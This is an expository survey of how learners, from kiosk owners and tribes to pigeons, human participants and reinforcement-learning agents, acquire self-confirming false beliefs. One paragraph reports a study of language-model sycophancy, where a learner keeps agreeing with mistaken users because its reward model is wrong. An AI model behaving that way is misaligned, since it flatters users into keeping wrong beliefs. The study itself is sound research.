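$$\beta(\sigma) = \frac{3 + 92\sigma}{1 + 24\sigma}$$

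sales per unit of price. The two prices look equally profitable when $\beta = 10/3$, which happens at $\sigma = 1/36$. If he has charged 10 less often than this, the line looks flat enough to make 10 attractive. He tries it, sells very little, and the line becomes steeper, so he goes back to 2. In the long run, he charges the bad price about once in 36 periods and earns 66.7 on average instead of 68.

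*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies firms that set prices by posterior sampling, a method in which the firm draws a hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts as if it were true. If the best price under each hypothesis produces sales that support another hypothesis, the price keeps changing forever, however much data the firm collects, even though the market stays the same. A firm can check for this in advance by working out which hypothesis the sales at each price would support.

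Spiegler gives an example of a cycle in which the learner gets a causal link backwards. A person believes that a diet lowers the level of a chemical in the blood and that a low level makes people healthy. In fact, the diet and good health both lower the level, and the diet has no effect on health.

To put numbers on it, suppose that he is healthy in half of all months, and that the chemical is high only in months when he is ill and not dieting. If he diets in a share $\alpha$ of months, he is healthy in $1/(1+\alpha)$ of the months with a low reading and in none of the months with a high one. Dieting guarantees a low reading, whereas without it he gets one only half the time. He therefore thinks that dieting raises his chance of being healthy by

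$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha} - \frac12 \cdot \frac{1}{1+\alpha} = \frac{1}{2(1+\alpha)}.$$

The imagined benefit is close to 1/2 if he rarely diets. The more he diets, the more often he gets a low reading while ill, so a low reading becomes a weaker sign of health and the imagined benefit falls towards 1/4. If a month of dieting is as unpleasant to him as a 1/3 chance of illness, the equilibrium is $\alpha = 1/2$, so he diets every other month on average, for no benefit. His dieting weakens the correlation between low readings and health that misled him, but doesn't remove it.

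Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the same theory to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. The learner in their model assumes that if users approve of agreement with probability $\theta$, they approve of honest correction with probability $1-\theta$. Suppose that users in fact approve of agreement 60 per cent of the time and of correction 80 per cent. A learner that always agrees sees 60 per cent approval, infers that correction would get 40, and continues to agree. If both rates were below 50 per cent, the learner would infer that whichever behaviour it was using was the worse one, and it would alternate. The learner knows that its action matters, but its model of rewards is wrong.

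### Whether a learner would notice

Comparing predictions with results would expose both the false belief about the fair coin and the mistake of the seller with two prices. When the seller charges 10, he expects about 6.7 sales but gets 2 on average, so a few dozen periods at that price would show him that no line he considers can be right. But other learners would pass the same check.

| Learner | Predicts for its own action | Observes | Predicts for another action | Truth |
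|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiosk, closed in the evening | arrival rate 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 if open | 0.8 |
| Seller producing 1 unit | competitor's high-output rate 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 after 2 units | 1/3 |
| Worker making no effort | success rate 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 with full effort | 9/10 |

In each row, the learner's predictions are perfect for everything it still does. In game theory, these are called self-confirming beliefs, although here each learner's set of hypotheses leaves out the true one. No test of fit will reveal the error, and a larger sample only makes the fit look more convincing.

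A more suspicious learner at the kiosk might sort the camera's records by whether the shutters were up. In the example history, it would find one customer over four open evenings and 20 over a hundred closed ones. Those rates are 25 and 20 per cent, so opening would seem to make no difference. But the learner's only evidence about open evenings comes from the same run of bad luck that led it to close the kiosk.

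### Which wrong models survive competition

A learner might still abandon a false model if it saw a better one. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent that uses one model while comparing it with a rival. The agent switches when the whole history is more probable under the rival by some fixed factor greater than one. Ba asks which models can survive against every possible rival, including the true model, meaning that the agent has a positive probability of eventually keeping them forever.

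Ba proves that a wrong model can survive against rival models if and only if it has an equilibrium in which it perfectly predicts the results of the actions taken, and which an agent using only that model could settle into for good. Surviving against the true model is as hard as surviving against all rivals.

The kiosk example shows why the true hypothesis has so little advantage over a false one. The false hypothesis is that the evening rate is 0.2 whatever the learner does. The true one is that the rate is 0.8 when the kiosk is open and 0.2 when it is closed. On the four open evenings, a customer came only once. The false hypothesis gives that sequence a probability of $0.2 \times 0.8^3 = 0.1024$, and the true one gives it $0.8 \times 0.2^3 = 0.0064$, so the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of the false hypothesis. The two make identical predictions for closed evenings, so the odds remain 16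 to 1 however many closed evenings follow.

Ba's result holds only if the agent starts with an entrenched belief, already close to the equilibrium one. If its initial belief is more spread out, there is always some rival model that it is certain to adopt at some point. Jin adds that when models contain a continuum of hypotheses, an agent that switches by Ba's rule settles on the model that can fit the data with fewer parameters to get right, or with more room for error in them. That model isn't necessarily closer to the truth. A rival that fixed the evening rate at exactly 0.2 would beat the kiosk's original model, which has to estimate the rate, even if the rival also ignored the shutters. Ba also finds that if the agent may compare any number of rivals at once, even the true model can lose, because one of the rivals will happen to fit the noise.

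Some false beliefs last longer than others because of the actions they lead to. In Ba's analysis of investors, extreme pessimists stay out of the stock market and see nothing that contradicts them, while extreme optimists trade and gradually learn what the market is like. Overconfidence in one's own ability also tends to outlast underconfidence. An overconfident worker gets less done than he expected and concludes that the return to effort is low. He then works less, which makes his results depend more on the ability he overrates and lowers his estimate of the return further. An underconfident worker overrates the return to effort and works harder, but this makes his results depend less on ability and brings his estimate of the return back down.

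Selecting models by profit is different from selecting them by how well they fit the data. The learners that open for both shifts earn twice as much as those that open for only one, so if the owners on a street compared takings and copied the highest earners, the evening closures might soon disappear. Ba cites similar work by Drew Fudenberg and Giacomo Lanzani, in which a few members of a population start to consider more hypotheses, and models spread if they lead to better-paid actions.

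But a false belief can be more profitable than a true one when learners play against each other, because it can change how an opponent behaves. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies populations whose members meet in pairs, and gives conditions under which newcomers with a wrong model can displace people with the correct one. Under those conditions, the wrong model must still leave its users something to learn. One of the paper's applications is to two competing firms that misjudge how sensitive demand is to price.

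### Learners that suspect their own model

A learner could also allow for the possibility that all its hypotheses are wrong. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, models an agent that does this by valuing each action pessimistically. For each hypothesis, the agent imagines that the true probabilities $p$ may differ from the predicted ones $q$, and looks for the worst case,

$$\min_p \left( E_p[u] + \frac{1}{\lambda} KL(p \,\|\, q) \right),$$

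where $u$ is the payoff. It then averages these values over its hypotheses. The second term is a penalty that keeps the imagined $p$ close to $q$. A larger $\lambda$ makes the penalty smaller, so the agent considers worse cases. In Lanzani's model, $\lambda$ rises when the agent's hypotheses explain the past badly and falls when they explain it well.

The agent's long-run behavior depends on how harshly it judges its hypotheses. If it is lenient and puts most failures down to chance, its actions converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as they would if it had no suspicions. If it is too demanding, it ends up preparing for the worst. If it judges its hypotheses roughly as a statistician would, its actions may cycle. Lanzani applies this to central banks. A cautious monetary policy has effects that the bank's models explain well, so the bank grows confident and tries a more aggressive policy. Its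 models explain the effects of that policy badly, so it returns to caution.

For the kiosk, suspicion of this kind makes things worse. Opening pays 1 if a customer comes and −1 if nobody does, while staying closed pays 0 for certain. If the learner's estimate is $\theta$, the pessimistic value of opening works out as

$$-\frac{1}{\lambda} \ln\!\left( \theta e^{-\lambda} + (1-\theta) e^{\lambda} \right).$$

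With $\lambda = 1$, this is positive only if $\theta$ is above 0.73, whereas an unsuspicious learner opens whenever $\theta$ is above 0.5. The suspicious learner starts with an estimate of 0.75, so it closes after a single empty evening. Its model then predicts the closed evenings so well that its suspicion fades and its threshold returns to 0.5, but by then its estimate is close to 0.2, so it stays closed.

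## Learners that credit themselves with effects they do not have

A learner with causation neglect overlooks an effect of its actions. The opposite mistake is to credit an action with an effect it lacks, like a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn because it believes the ritual makes the sun rise. A learner can make this mistake even if it considers the true hypothesis, as long as nothing it observes favours that hypothesis over the false one.

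### Beliefs that are right about everything that happens

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others. These beliefs must be correct about every situation that arises in play, but they may be wrong about situations that never arise. A Nash equilibrium requires them to be correct about those too.

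For a single learner, the environment takes the place of the other players. An action $a$ and a belief then form a self-confirming equilibrium if $a$ is the best action given the belief, and every hypothesis $\theta$ to which the belief gives weight satisfies

$$Q_\theta(y \mid a) = Q(y \mid a) \quad \text{for all outcomes } y.$$

In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a hypothesis only has to fit the data at least as well as the others in the set, even if it fits badly. Here it has to fit the data from the learner's chosen action perfectly. The true hypothesis always does, so the learner can keep giving it some weight forever without ever giving it more.

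In the example from Halpern and colleagues, the tribe expects a payoff of 9 on a day with the ritual and 0 on a day without it. A sunrise after the ritual is no evidence either way, so even a tribe that gave the true model a 1 per cent chance would still give it 1 per cent after ten thousand such dawns. The tribe nevertheless concludes every morning that its model must be right because it predicted the sunrise.

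Halpern and colleagues also specify what the tribe would believe after seeing something it had thought impossible. If the sun rose even once without the ritual, the tribe would switch permanently to the true model.

### Actions that expose the mistake

The colonial governor who paid a bounty for dead cobras also credited his action with an effect it did not have. In the formal version of the story, the snake population can be 0, 1 or 2. Each unit of population lowers the governor's payoff by 2, and the bounty lowers it by 1. He expects the bounty to reduce the population from 1 to 0, for a payoff of −1 instead of −2. But his model leaves out snake breeding, and the population rises to 2, for a payoff of −5. He then adopts the true model and withdraws the bounty.

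His original model and the true one predict the same outcome when there is no bounty. If the bounty had cost more than 2, he would never have offered it, and he could have kept believing for the rest of his life that it would get rid of the snakes.

A learner whose initial set of models includes the true one must eventually stop changing its beliefs if nothing in its world happens by chance. Halpern and colleagues prove this by noting that each change of belief rules out at least one of finitely many models. Chance makes endless switching possible, as in their third example, where a learner chooses between left and right and each succeeds half the time. The learner considers only two models. In one, right succeeds 75 per cent of the time and left 50 per cent, and in the other these rates are reversed.

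When the learner favours right, it sees right succeed half the time, as the other model predicts, so it comes to favour left. Left then also succeeds half the time, so the learner switches back. A success with either action multiplies the odds in favour of that action by 1.5 and a failure halves them, so a success and a failure together reduce them by a quarter. Switching doesn't lower the learner's success rate, since both actions are equally good. But the learner always expects its preferred action to succeed at least 62.5 per cent of the time, so unlike the tribe, it could discover from its own records that something was wrong.

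### How much a patient learner would find out

A tribe with some doubts might skip a day to see what happened. Suppose a sunrise is worth 10 and the ritual costs 1, which gives the payoffs of 9 and 0. If the tribe gives the truth a probability $p$, skipping one day loses it 9 with probability $1-p$. With probability $p$, the tribe learns that it can drop the ritual, and it gains 1 on that day and on every later one. If a payoff tomorrow counts $\delta$ times as much as the same payoff today, skipping is worthwhile when

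$$\frac{p}{1-\delta} > 9\,(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.01$, the right-hand side is 8.91. If $\delta = 0.99$, a payoff 69 days away counts half as much as one today, and the left-hand side is only 1. If $\delta = 0.999$, a payoff has to be nearly two years away to count half as much, and the left-hand side is 10. So the more patient tribe skips a day and learns the truth, while the less patient one performs the ritual forever with the same 1 per cent of doubt.

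Even patient learners do not uncover every false belief of this kind. In *Superstition and Rational Learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2006) compare two superstitions that could deter crime. One is that lightning strikes criminals. The other is that the guilty are more likely to drown than the innocent. Under the Code of Hammurabi, an accused man had to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house, and if he survived, the accuser was put to death. This law makes sense only if the second belief is true.

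Young people who grow up believing that lightning strikes criminals will, if they are patient enough, commit a few crimes, discover that lightning strikes them no more often than anyone else, and stop believing it. In the river case, young people who try crime learn that it really is dangerous, because enough of the accused drown, whether or not they are guilty. There, the accusers hold the false belief that their honesty protects them, when an accuser who lies runs exactly the same risk.

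An accuser could discover this by making a false accusation. But accusers can act only after a crime, and crimes are rare, so anyone who learned the truth would wait a long time to benefit from it. *Superstition and Rational Learning* proves that, in a class of simple games, such beliefs can survive even among very patient learners. The false belief has to concern events at least two steps away from what normally happens, here a crime followed by a lie. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that a criminal might also be the accuser and would then have plenty of chances to experiment, which weakens the example.

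These learners can at least name the possibility they want to test. Halpern and colleagues propose a way for a learner to value surprises it cannot describe. It attaches to each action $a$ a probability $\xi(a)$ that something inexplicable will happen, and it makes a single guess $v^*$ at how good life would be after such a surprise. Leaving aside the chance of surprises later on, the value of an action becomes

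$$\xi(a)\,v^* + \big(1-\xi(a)\big)\,V(a),$$

where $V(a)$ is its value according to the models the learner knows.

For the tribe with $\delta = 0.99$, performing the ritual forever is worth 900, and skipping it once is worth 891 if the old model is right. Even if the tribe is sure that skipping will lead to something unexpected, it will skip a day only if $v^*$ is above 900, meaning that it expects the unknown to be better than its current life. Halpern and colleagues also observe that the unknown becomes attractive only when the familiar options have low value. Their proposal doesn't include a way to estimate $v^*$, and a tribe that is content has little reason to make a high estimate.

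### Superstition in pigeons

Skinner ran the best-known experiment on false beliefs of this kind, reported in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). He kept eight pigeons at 75 per cent of their normal weight, and a clock offered them food for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six of them developed behaviour so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting it. One turned anticlockwise around the cage, another thrust its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

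Skinner thought the birds had learned from coincidences. A pigeon happens to be turning when food arrives, so it turns more often, which makes it more likely to be turning when food next arrives. In one case, he lengthened the interval between feedings to a minute, and the bird settled into hopping from one foot to the other. After he stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. The hopping returned when he resumed the food. When he let the hopping die out again and then restarted the food, the bird took to walking around the cage instead.

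If Skinner's explanation were right, this would be a simple case of self-generated data strengthening a false belief. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with four pigeons and recorded what each bird did in every second between meals. Food came every 12 seconds in one condition and every 8 seconds on average in another. Soon after eating, the birds did various things, such as turning or flapping their wings. They then switched to a single activity that lasted until the next meal, which for all four birds was eventually pecking at the wall around the food opening.

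The way the birds came to peck is difficult to reconcile with learning from coincidences. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, so they were usually doing this when food arrived. According to Skinner, the behavior should have become stronger. Instead, it disappeared abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, without having pecked in any earlier session. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, calls the result "a direct contradiction" of Skinner's account.

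Staddon and Simmelhag suggest that the birds mostly came to do at mealtime what food makes pigeons do, which is peck. They also suspect that some of Skinner's rituals were the activities that follow a meal, which can be more striking than the pecking but rarely coincide with food. Skinner maintained his view. In a later passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, he wrote that he had repeated the demonstration many times and that the form of the ritual was unpredictable. Even so, the pigeons are poor evidence that coincidences alone can teach a learner a false cause, because the birds stopped doing what had most often coincided with food.

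### People who treat nearly every patient

Experiments on people provide better evidence, because people can report what they believe. Psychologists call the mistake an *illusion of control*, or a *causal illusion* when the supposed cause need not be the person's own action. In a typical experiment, participants play doctors who can give each of a series of fictitious patients a drug. The patients recover equally often with and without it, so the *contingency*,

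$$\Delta P = P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{drug}) - P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{no drug}),$$

is zero. Participants then rate how well the drug works.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *Reducing the causal illusion*, ran three such experiments with about 200 people each. Every participant saw 30 patients, and 70 per cent recovered with or without the drug. Some participants read that money for the drug was plentiful and others that it usually ran out, though everyone could afford to treat all 30. In the first two experiments, participants who thought they had plenty of money treated more patients and rated the useless drug as more effective. Statistically, the difference in how often they treated accounted for all of the difference in their ratings.

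How often a doctor gives the drug does not change its effect, but a doctor who gives it more often learns less about untreated patients. The table shows what participants can expect to see when they treat different numbers of patients. The last column is the standard deviation of the difference between the two observed recovery rates, which is the typical gap that chance alone produces.

| Patients treated, out of 30 | Treated patients who recover | Untreated patients who recover | Typical chance difference between the recovery rates |
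|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 17 percentage points |
| 24 | 16.8 | 4.2 | 21 percentage points |
| 27 | 18.9 | 2.1 | 28 percentage points |
| 29 | 20.3 | 0.7 | 47 percentage points |
| 30 | 21 | 0 | no comparison possible |

A doctor who treats 27 of 30 patients sees about 19 of them recover. Only three patients are untreated, and there is a 22 per cent chance that at most one of them recovers, which would make the drug seem to at least double the recovery rate. A doctor who treats all 30 sees 21 recoveries and, like the tribe, has nothing to compare them with. Any learner that always follows its own rule has the same problem, including a language-model agent that writes itself lessons from its own runs.

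Chance could also make the drug look harmful, since there is a 34 per cent probability that all three untreated patients recover. But doctors tend to discover that mistake, because a doctor who thinks the drug is harmful stops giving it and soon has many untreated patients to compare with the earlier treated ones, while one who thinks it helps keeps treating nearly everyone. Participants in these experiments also rated the drug from 0 to 100, so they could overrate it but could not report that it did harm. Vinas and colleagues note that scales with negative values produce smaller illusions.

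Treating nearly everyone is reasonable if the drug might help and money is plentiful, and the instructions asked participants to heal as many patients as possible. Vinas and colleagues offered participants a bonus of up to £2, on top of a £1 fee, for a rating close to the correct answer of zero. The bonus made no detectable difference, whether they announced it just before the rating or before the first patient.

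Advice worked better. In the third experiment, some participants read that people often misjudge causes, and that they should compare recoveries with and without the drug. This advice led participants with plenty of money to treat less often and rate the drug lower. It made no significant difference to those with little money, who treated fewer patients anyway. The advice also changed participants' goal from healing patients to finding out whether the drug worked, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the new goal from that of the information. This time the budget had no significant effect on the ratings, although it still affected how often people treated.

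Telling people that patients were assigned to treatment at random seems not to help, even though random assignment rules out confounders. Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia (2025), in *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*, told half their participants that chance alone decided which patients got the treatment, but this did not reduce the illusion.

### Rival explanations of the illusion

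Psychologists long explained the illusion of control as a way of protecting self-esteem, because people who try to make something happen like to think they succeeded. Yarritu, Matute and Vadillo (2013), in *Illusion of Control*, tested this explanation against one based on how often people act. They paired each participant who gave out a medicine with an observer who only watched. According to Mapping Ignorance's *The illusion of control*, one group gave the medicine to about 70 per cent of patients and another to about 30 per cent, and 80 per cent of patients recovered whether or not they got it. If self-esteem were responsible, only the people who made the choices should have had the illusion. According to CORDIS's *The illusion of control*, the illusion was strongest when patients got the medicine often, whether participants gave it or only watched.

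This is stronger evidence than the budget experiments provide, because the observers could not choose how often they saw the medicine used. It also casts doubt on an earlier experiment in which people had a stronger illusion about their own actions than about neutral events. The review *Illusions of causality* points out that the experiment's report omits how often participants acted, so personally involved participants may simply have acted more.

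A similar reinterpretation applies to *depressive realism*, the finding that depressed people judge their lack of control more accurately than others. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* attributes this to passivity. Depressed participants respond less often, so fewer of their responses happen to coincide with the outcome. Their accuracy may therefore come from better data rather than better judgment.

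How often people act explains only part of the variation in how much control they claim. In *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control*, how often participants gave a useless medicine had a correlation of 0.42 with how much control they claimed, which accounts for about 17 per cent of the variance. Gamblers rated their control at 71 on average, and other participants rated theirs at 57.

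Some of the illusion may be a sensible response to misleading data. *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* reports that people falsely claimed control mostly when their actions happened to correlate with the outcomes. Simulated agents that were sensitive to such correlations but had no other bias also developed illusions of control. This fits the last column of the table, since chance produces larger differences when one of the two groups is small.

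People might also be more willing to say "cause" when causes or outcomes are frequent. *When is a causal illusion an illusion* reviews experiments that separate this willingness from the ability to tell real causal relations from absent ones. Frequent outcomes and larger payoffs for correctly reporting a cause both made people more willing to report one, but no worse at detecting one. If that holds generally, a high rating for a useless drug may partly reflect a low threshold for saying that it works. The low threshold still matters if people act on their answers, because someone who says the drug works will keep using it. *Previous knowledge can induce an illusion of causality through actively biasing behavior* describes how prior beliefs affect how often people act, which in turn contributes to the illusion.

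### Certainty traps

A learner that knows it lacks a comparison may still avoid making one, because it dislikes unknown odds. Economists call this dislike *ambiguity aversion*. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2017), in *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases*, study learners that value an action by

$$V(a) = \phi^{-1}\!\left(\sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\, \phi\big(R_\theta(a)\big)\right),$$

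where $\mu(\theta)$ is the weight on hypothesis $\theta$ and $R_\theta(a)$ is the average payoff of action $a$ under it. If $\phi$ is a straight line, this is the ordinary average. If $\phi$ curves downwards, as a logarithm does, disagreement between the hypotheses reduces the value of the action.

Suppose that each of two actions gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The learner thinks the first succeeds with probability 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and the second with probability 0.3 or 0.8, with the possibilities for each action equally likely. The averages are 0.50 and 0.55. With a logarithmic $\phi$, the values are 0.45 and 0.49, so the learner still prefers the second action. But suppose that only the first is available for a while, and the learner finds out that it succeeds exactly half the time. Its value rises to 0.50, and a learner that considers only the next reward will now stay with it when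 the second becomes available. The first action's average was 0.50 all along, and its value rose only because the learner became certain of its probability of success.

Battigalli and colleagues call such actions "certainty traps". They prove that the learner's beliefs and actions settle down, and that the final belief gives weight only to hypotheses that fit the final action's results perfectly. The final action is the best one for the next period, given that belief. Greater ambiguity aversion increases the number of actions the learner could settle on and makes it less likely to leave whichever one it reaches. They show by example, but do not prove in general, that it also discourages experimentation before the learner settles. These learners are unsure only about which of their hypotheses is right, while Lanzani's agent suspects that all of its hypotheses are wrong.

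An extremely ambiguity-averse learner judges each action by the worst hypothesis it still considers possible. For the tribe, the worst case after skipping the ritual is a day without sun, while a day with the ritual gives a reward of 9 under either model. Such a tribe will never skip the ritual, however patient it is, even if it thinks the ritual is almost certainly useless.

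## Spurious features in reinforcement learning

The learners described so far compare a few explicit hypotheses or estimate a few numbers. A neural network that learns by trial and error from rewards instead takes in everything the program observes and gradually adjusts how the program chooses actions, without being told which observations matter. Suau and colleagues, who coined the term *policy confounding*, used small simulated mazes to show that such a network can come to rely on a feature that is correlated with reward only because of the way the program usually acts.

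### A maze with two routes

The paper's main example is the Frozen T-Maze. At the start, the agent (the program that acts) sees a green or purple signal that indicates which of two goals at the far end is the right one. Reaching the right goal gives a reward of 1, reaching the wrong one gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent can always see where it is, but it sees the signal only at the start, so it has to remember the color.

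A trained agent takes an upper route after a green signal and a lower route after a purple one. Its location then reveals which signal it saw, so it can forget the signal and still reach the right goal every time. Unlike the kiosk's false belief about evenings, this habit does no harm as long as the agent stays on its usual routes. Suau and colleagues then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made agents slide from one route to the other. The agents' average return dropped because they relied on their location, which no longer matched the signal.

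To see when the agents stopped using the signal, Suau and colleagues switched it from green to purple in the agents' memory, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much the agents' choices shifted. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly influenced choices at the far end of the upper route. By 100,000 steps, it influenced them only at the start. The agents had learned to use the signal where it mattered, then stopped using it there once their own behaviour made it redundant.

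### Enough information for one policy

Let $s$ stand for everything the agent has observed, and let the *representation* $\Phi(s)$ be the part of it that the agent's decisions depend on. A representation is *Markov* if, in every possible situation, it predicts the next reward and its own next value as accurately as all of $s$ does. In the T-Maze, the signal and the current location together form a Markov representation, but neither does alone.

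A representation is *π-Markov* if it predicts equally well in the situations that the policy $\pi$ produces, for the actions that $\pi$ takes. Under the trained policy, location alone meets this weaker condition from the second step on. The test for policy confounding, which the kiosk example gave in words, is whether

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^\pi(do(\Phi(s)), a)$$

for some situation and action, or whether the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what comes next. At the green goal, the left side is +1, because the trained agent goes there only after a green signal. The right side also covers situations that the policy never reaches, so it can be +1 or −1, because an agent that someone placed there might have seen either signal.

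Suau and colleagues prove that if a policy lets a representation omit a variable that the task as a whole requires, the policy has confounded that representation. Without confounding, the shorter representation would work in every situation, so the task would not require the variable.

### Tests in three grid worlds

Suau and colleagues used two other small environments. In Key2Door, the agent must pick up a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. During training it starts near the key, so it always has the key by the time it approaches the door. In the test, it starts near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent learns a path along the top row of a grid and can ignore which row it is in, until a diversion sign forces it into the bottom row. The agent can always see which row it is in, so forgetting cannot explain a failure here.

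They compared two standard training methods, with ten random seeds for each. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) updates a policy using only data that the current policy has just produced. DQN (deep Q-network) keeps past steps in a *replay buffer* and trains on samples from it, so its data come from a mixture of older and newer policies. The table shows how the agents performed in the changed environments as training went on.

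| Training method | Frozen T-Maze | Key2Door | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | declined | declined | declined |
| DQN, buffer of 100,000 steps | stayed optimal | stayed optimal | stayed optimal |
| DQN, buffer of 10,000 steps | declined | declined | declined |
| DQN, small buffer, final exploration rate 0.1 | held up | no improvement | improved |
| PPO, 20 per cent random actions | held up | no improvement | improved |

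PPO's performance in the changed environments first rose with its training performance, and fell only when the agent committed to a particular path. DQN at first explored completely at random, and it stopped exploring after 20,000 steps. The large buffer still held those early steps long afterwards, while the small one soon held almost only the agent's settled behavior.

Suau's later paper, *Breaking Habits* (2025), suggests why noise failed in Key2Door. It calculates how often an agent in a similar corridor has the key when it reaches the last cell before the door. The agent has the key in 83 per cent of visits if it moves at random, and in 99.9 per cent if it makes the right move 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 20 per cent of actions with random ones in a corridor with two directions still leaves 90 per cent of moves right, because half the random moves are right. To arrive without the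 key, the agent would have to make four more wrong moves than right ones. In Diversion, a single stray step can take the agent to the bottom row.

### How the size of an update matters

*Breaking Habits* also gives a reason for PPO's failure that has little to do with where its data come from. Methods like PPO make an action more likely in proportion to a score. One possible score is $Q(s,a)$, the average total reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Another is the *advantage*,

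$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(\Phi(s)),$$

where $V(\Phi(s))$ is the average value of all the situations that look the same to the agent.

Suppose an agent in Key2Door relies only on its location, moves at random and has reached the last cell before the door. Moving towards the door has a $Q$ of 1 with the key and 0 without it. If $Q$ is the score, each success makes this move more likely, and a failure has no effect. The agent succeeds on most visits, so it learns to move towards the door whether or not it has the key. The advantage is $Q$ minus the cell's average value of 0.695, which gives +0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it. If the advantage is the score instead, a failure counts more than twice as much as a success, in the opposite direction.

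Averaged over unlimited data, $Q$ and advantages produce the same change in the policy. They differ in practice because training uses small batches, which may contain no failures. PPO normally uses advantages, but most versions first rescale them within each batch, which removes the extra weight that advantages give to rare cases. Suau found that PPO without the rescaling did well in all three changed environments, while PPO trained on $Q$ did badly. Larger batches helped the agents trained on $Q$ in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

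The agents trained on advantages in the T-Maze also kept taking varied routes, while those trained on $Q$ settled on one route for each signal. So the advantage may have helped partly by keeping the agents' data varied. Either way, PPO did worse than DQN in the original experiments partly because of a detail in how programmers usually implement PPO.

### Agents that read the clock

The T-Maze agent ignores something it needs, but an agent can also rely on something irrelevant, as the kiosk's learner does with the time of day. The closest experimental match is in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019), which trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarded them for moving to the right, and tested them on 11 new levels. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agents' choices highlighted the timer, along with clouds and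 other background objects.

Song and colleagues then showed agents only the scoreboard, which contains the timer. The agents still reached the target reward of 5,000 in training without seeing the character or the obstacles. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training instead raised the average reward on the new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gains are probably not due to chance, but they are modest, and the agents may have been relying on other irrelevant features too.

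The timer works as a guide because the game is predictable. An agent that always makes the same moves is always in the same place after twelve seconds. Suau and colleagues give a small example in which an agent must follow a path through a grid and can see both its location and the number of steps taken. If it always starts in the same cell and makes the same moves, it can choose each move from the step count alone. But if an agent relying on the count slipped and lost one step, it would make every later turn one cell too early. Their mathematics also allows for this case, since a π-Markov representation can contain a variable that is useless for the task in general.

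As at the kiosk, the timer is informative only because the learner's own behaviour follows it. The game experiment shows only that the timer could guide the agents' actions, not that they treated it as the cause of their rewards. It also tested them on new levels, where even an agent that ignored the timer would face unfamiliar obstacles.

### Does acting make a learner immune?

An agent that learns from its own actions sets those actions itself, which might seem to protect it from such mistakes. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) write in *Causal Reinforcement Learning* that an agent learning only from its current policy's data can directly learn the total effects of its actions, because those data are interventional. They associate spurious correlations with learning from other policies' data. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) likewise traces such correlations to experience from an old policy.

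*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that learns a video game from recordings of a demonstrator's play. The agent can't see the opponent, but the demonstrator could. Shots through the centre look better to the agent than they are, because the demonstrator's choice of shot depended on where the opponent was.

But in the T-Maze, PPO learned only from its current policy's data and picked up the spurious link, while DQN avoided it by training on a mixture of old and new data. Although the agent's actions are interventions, the features it observes are not set by intervention. The agent's location in the T-Maze depends on the signal because it results from earlier actions, which the agent chose in response to the signal.

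*Breaking Habits* defines the value of an action, for an agent that sees only certain features, in a way that separates the two:

$$Q^\pi(\Phi, a) = \sum_{s:\,\Phi(s)=\Phi} P^\pi(s \mid \Phi)\, Q^\pi(s, a).$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the effect of an action in a fully described situation, which the agent can learn by acting. $P^\pi(s \mid \Phi)$ is the probability of each situation given the features the agent sees, and it depends on the agent's policy. In the last cell of Key2Door, moving towards the door has an average value of 0.83 for an agent that has been moving at random and 0.999 for one that usually moves correctly. Each average is correct for the policy that produced it, but the move has no value for an agent placed there without the key. Deng and colleagues do not claim full immunity, and they treat irrelevant features as a separate problem of generalisation.

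Even actions can mislead a model that lacks information the policy used to choose them. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that meets a friendly or a dangerous bear with equal probability and hugs only the friendly ones. A model that records the hugs but not the type of bear estimates the value of hugging at near 1, although hugging every bear would be worth 0.25 on average. This error is close to self-delusion, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about hidden facts.

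Features can also be correlated for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that sees heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night, because people's routines depend on the time of day. The car's choice of actions doesn't break the correlation between brightness and traffic. When Ding and colleagues changed this correlation in a driving simulator, a standard agent's reward fell from 1.00 to 0.56. Six alternative methods, several of them designed to make agents robust, scored between 0.47 and 0.55.

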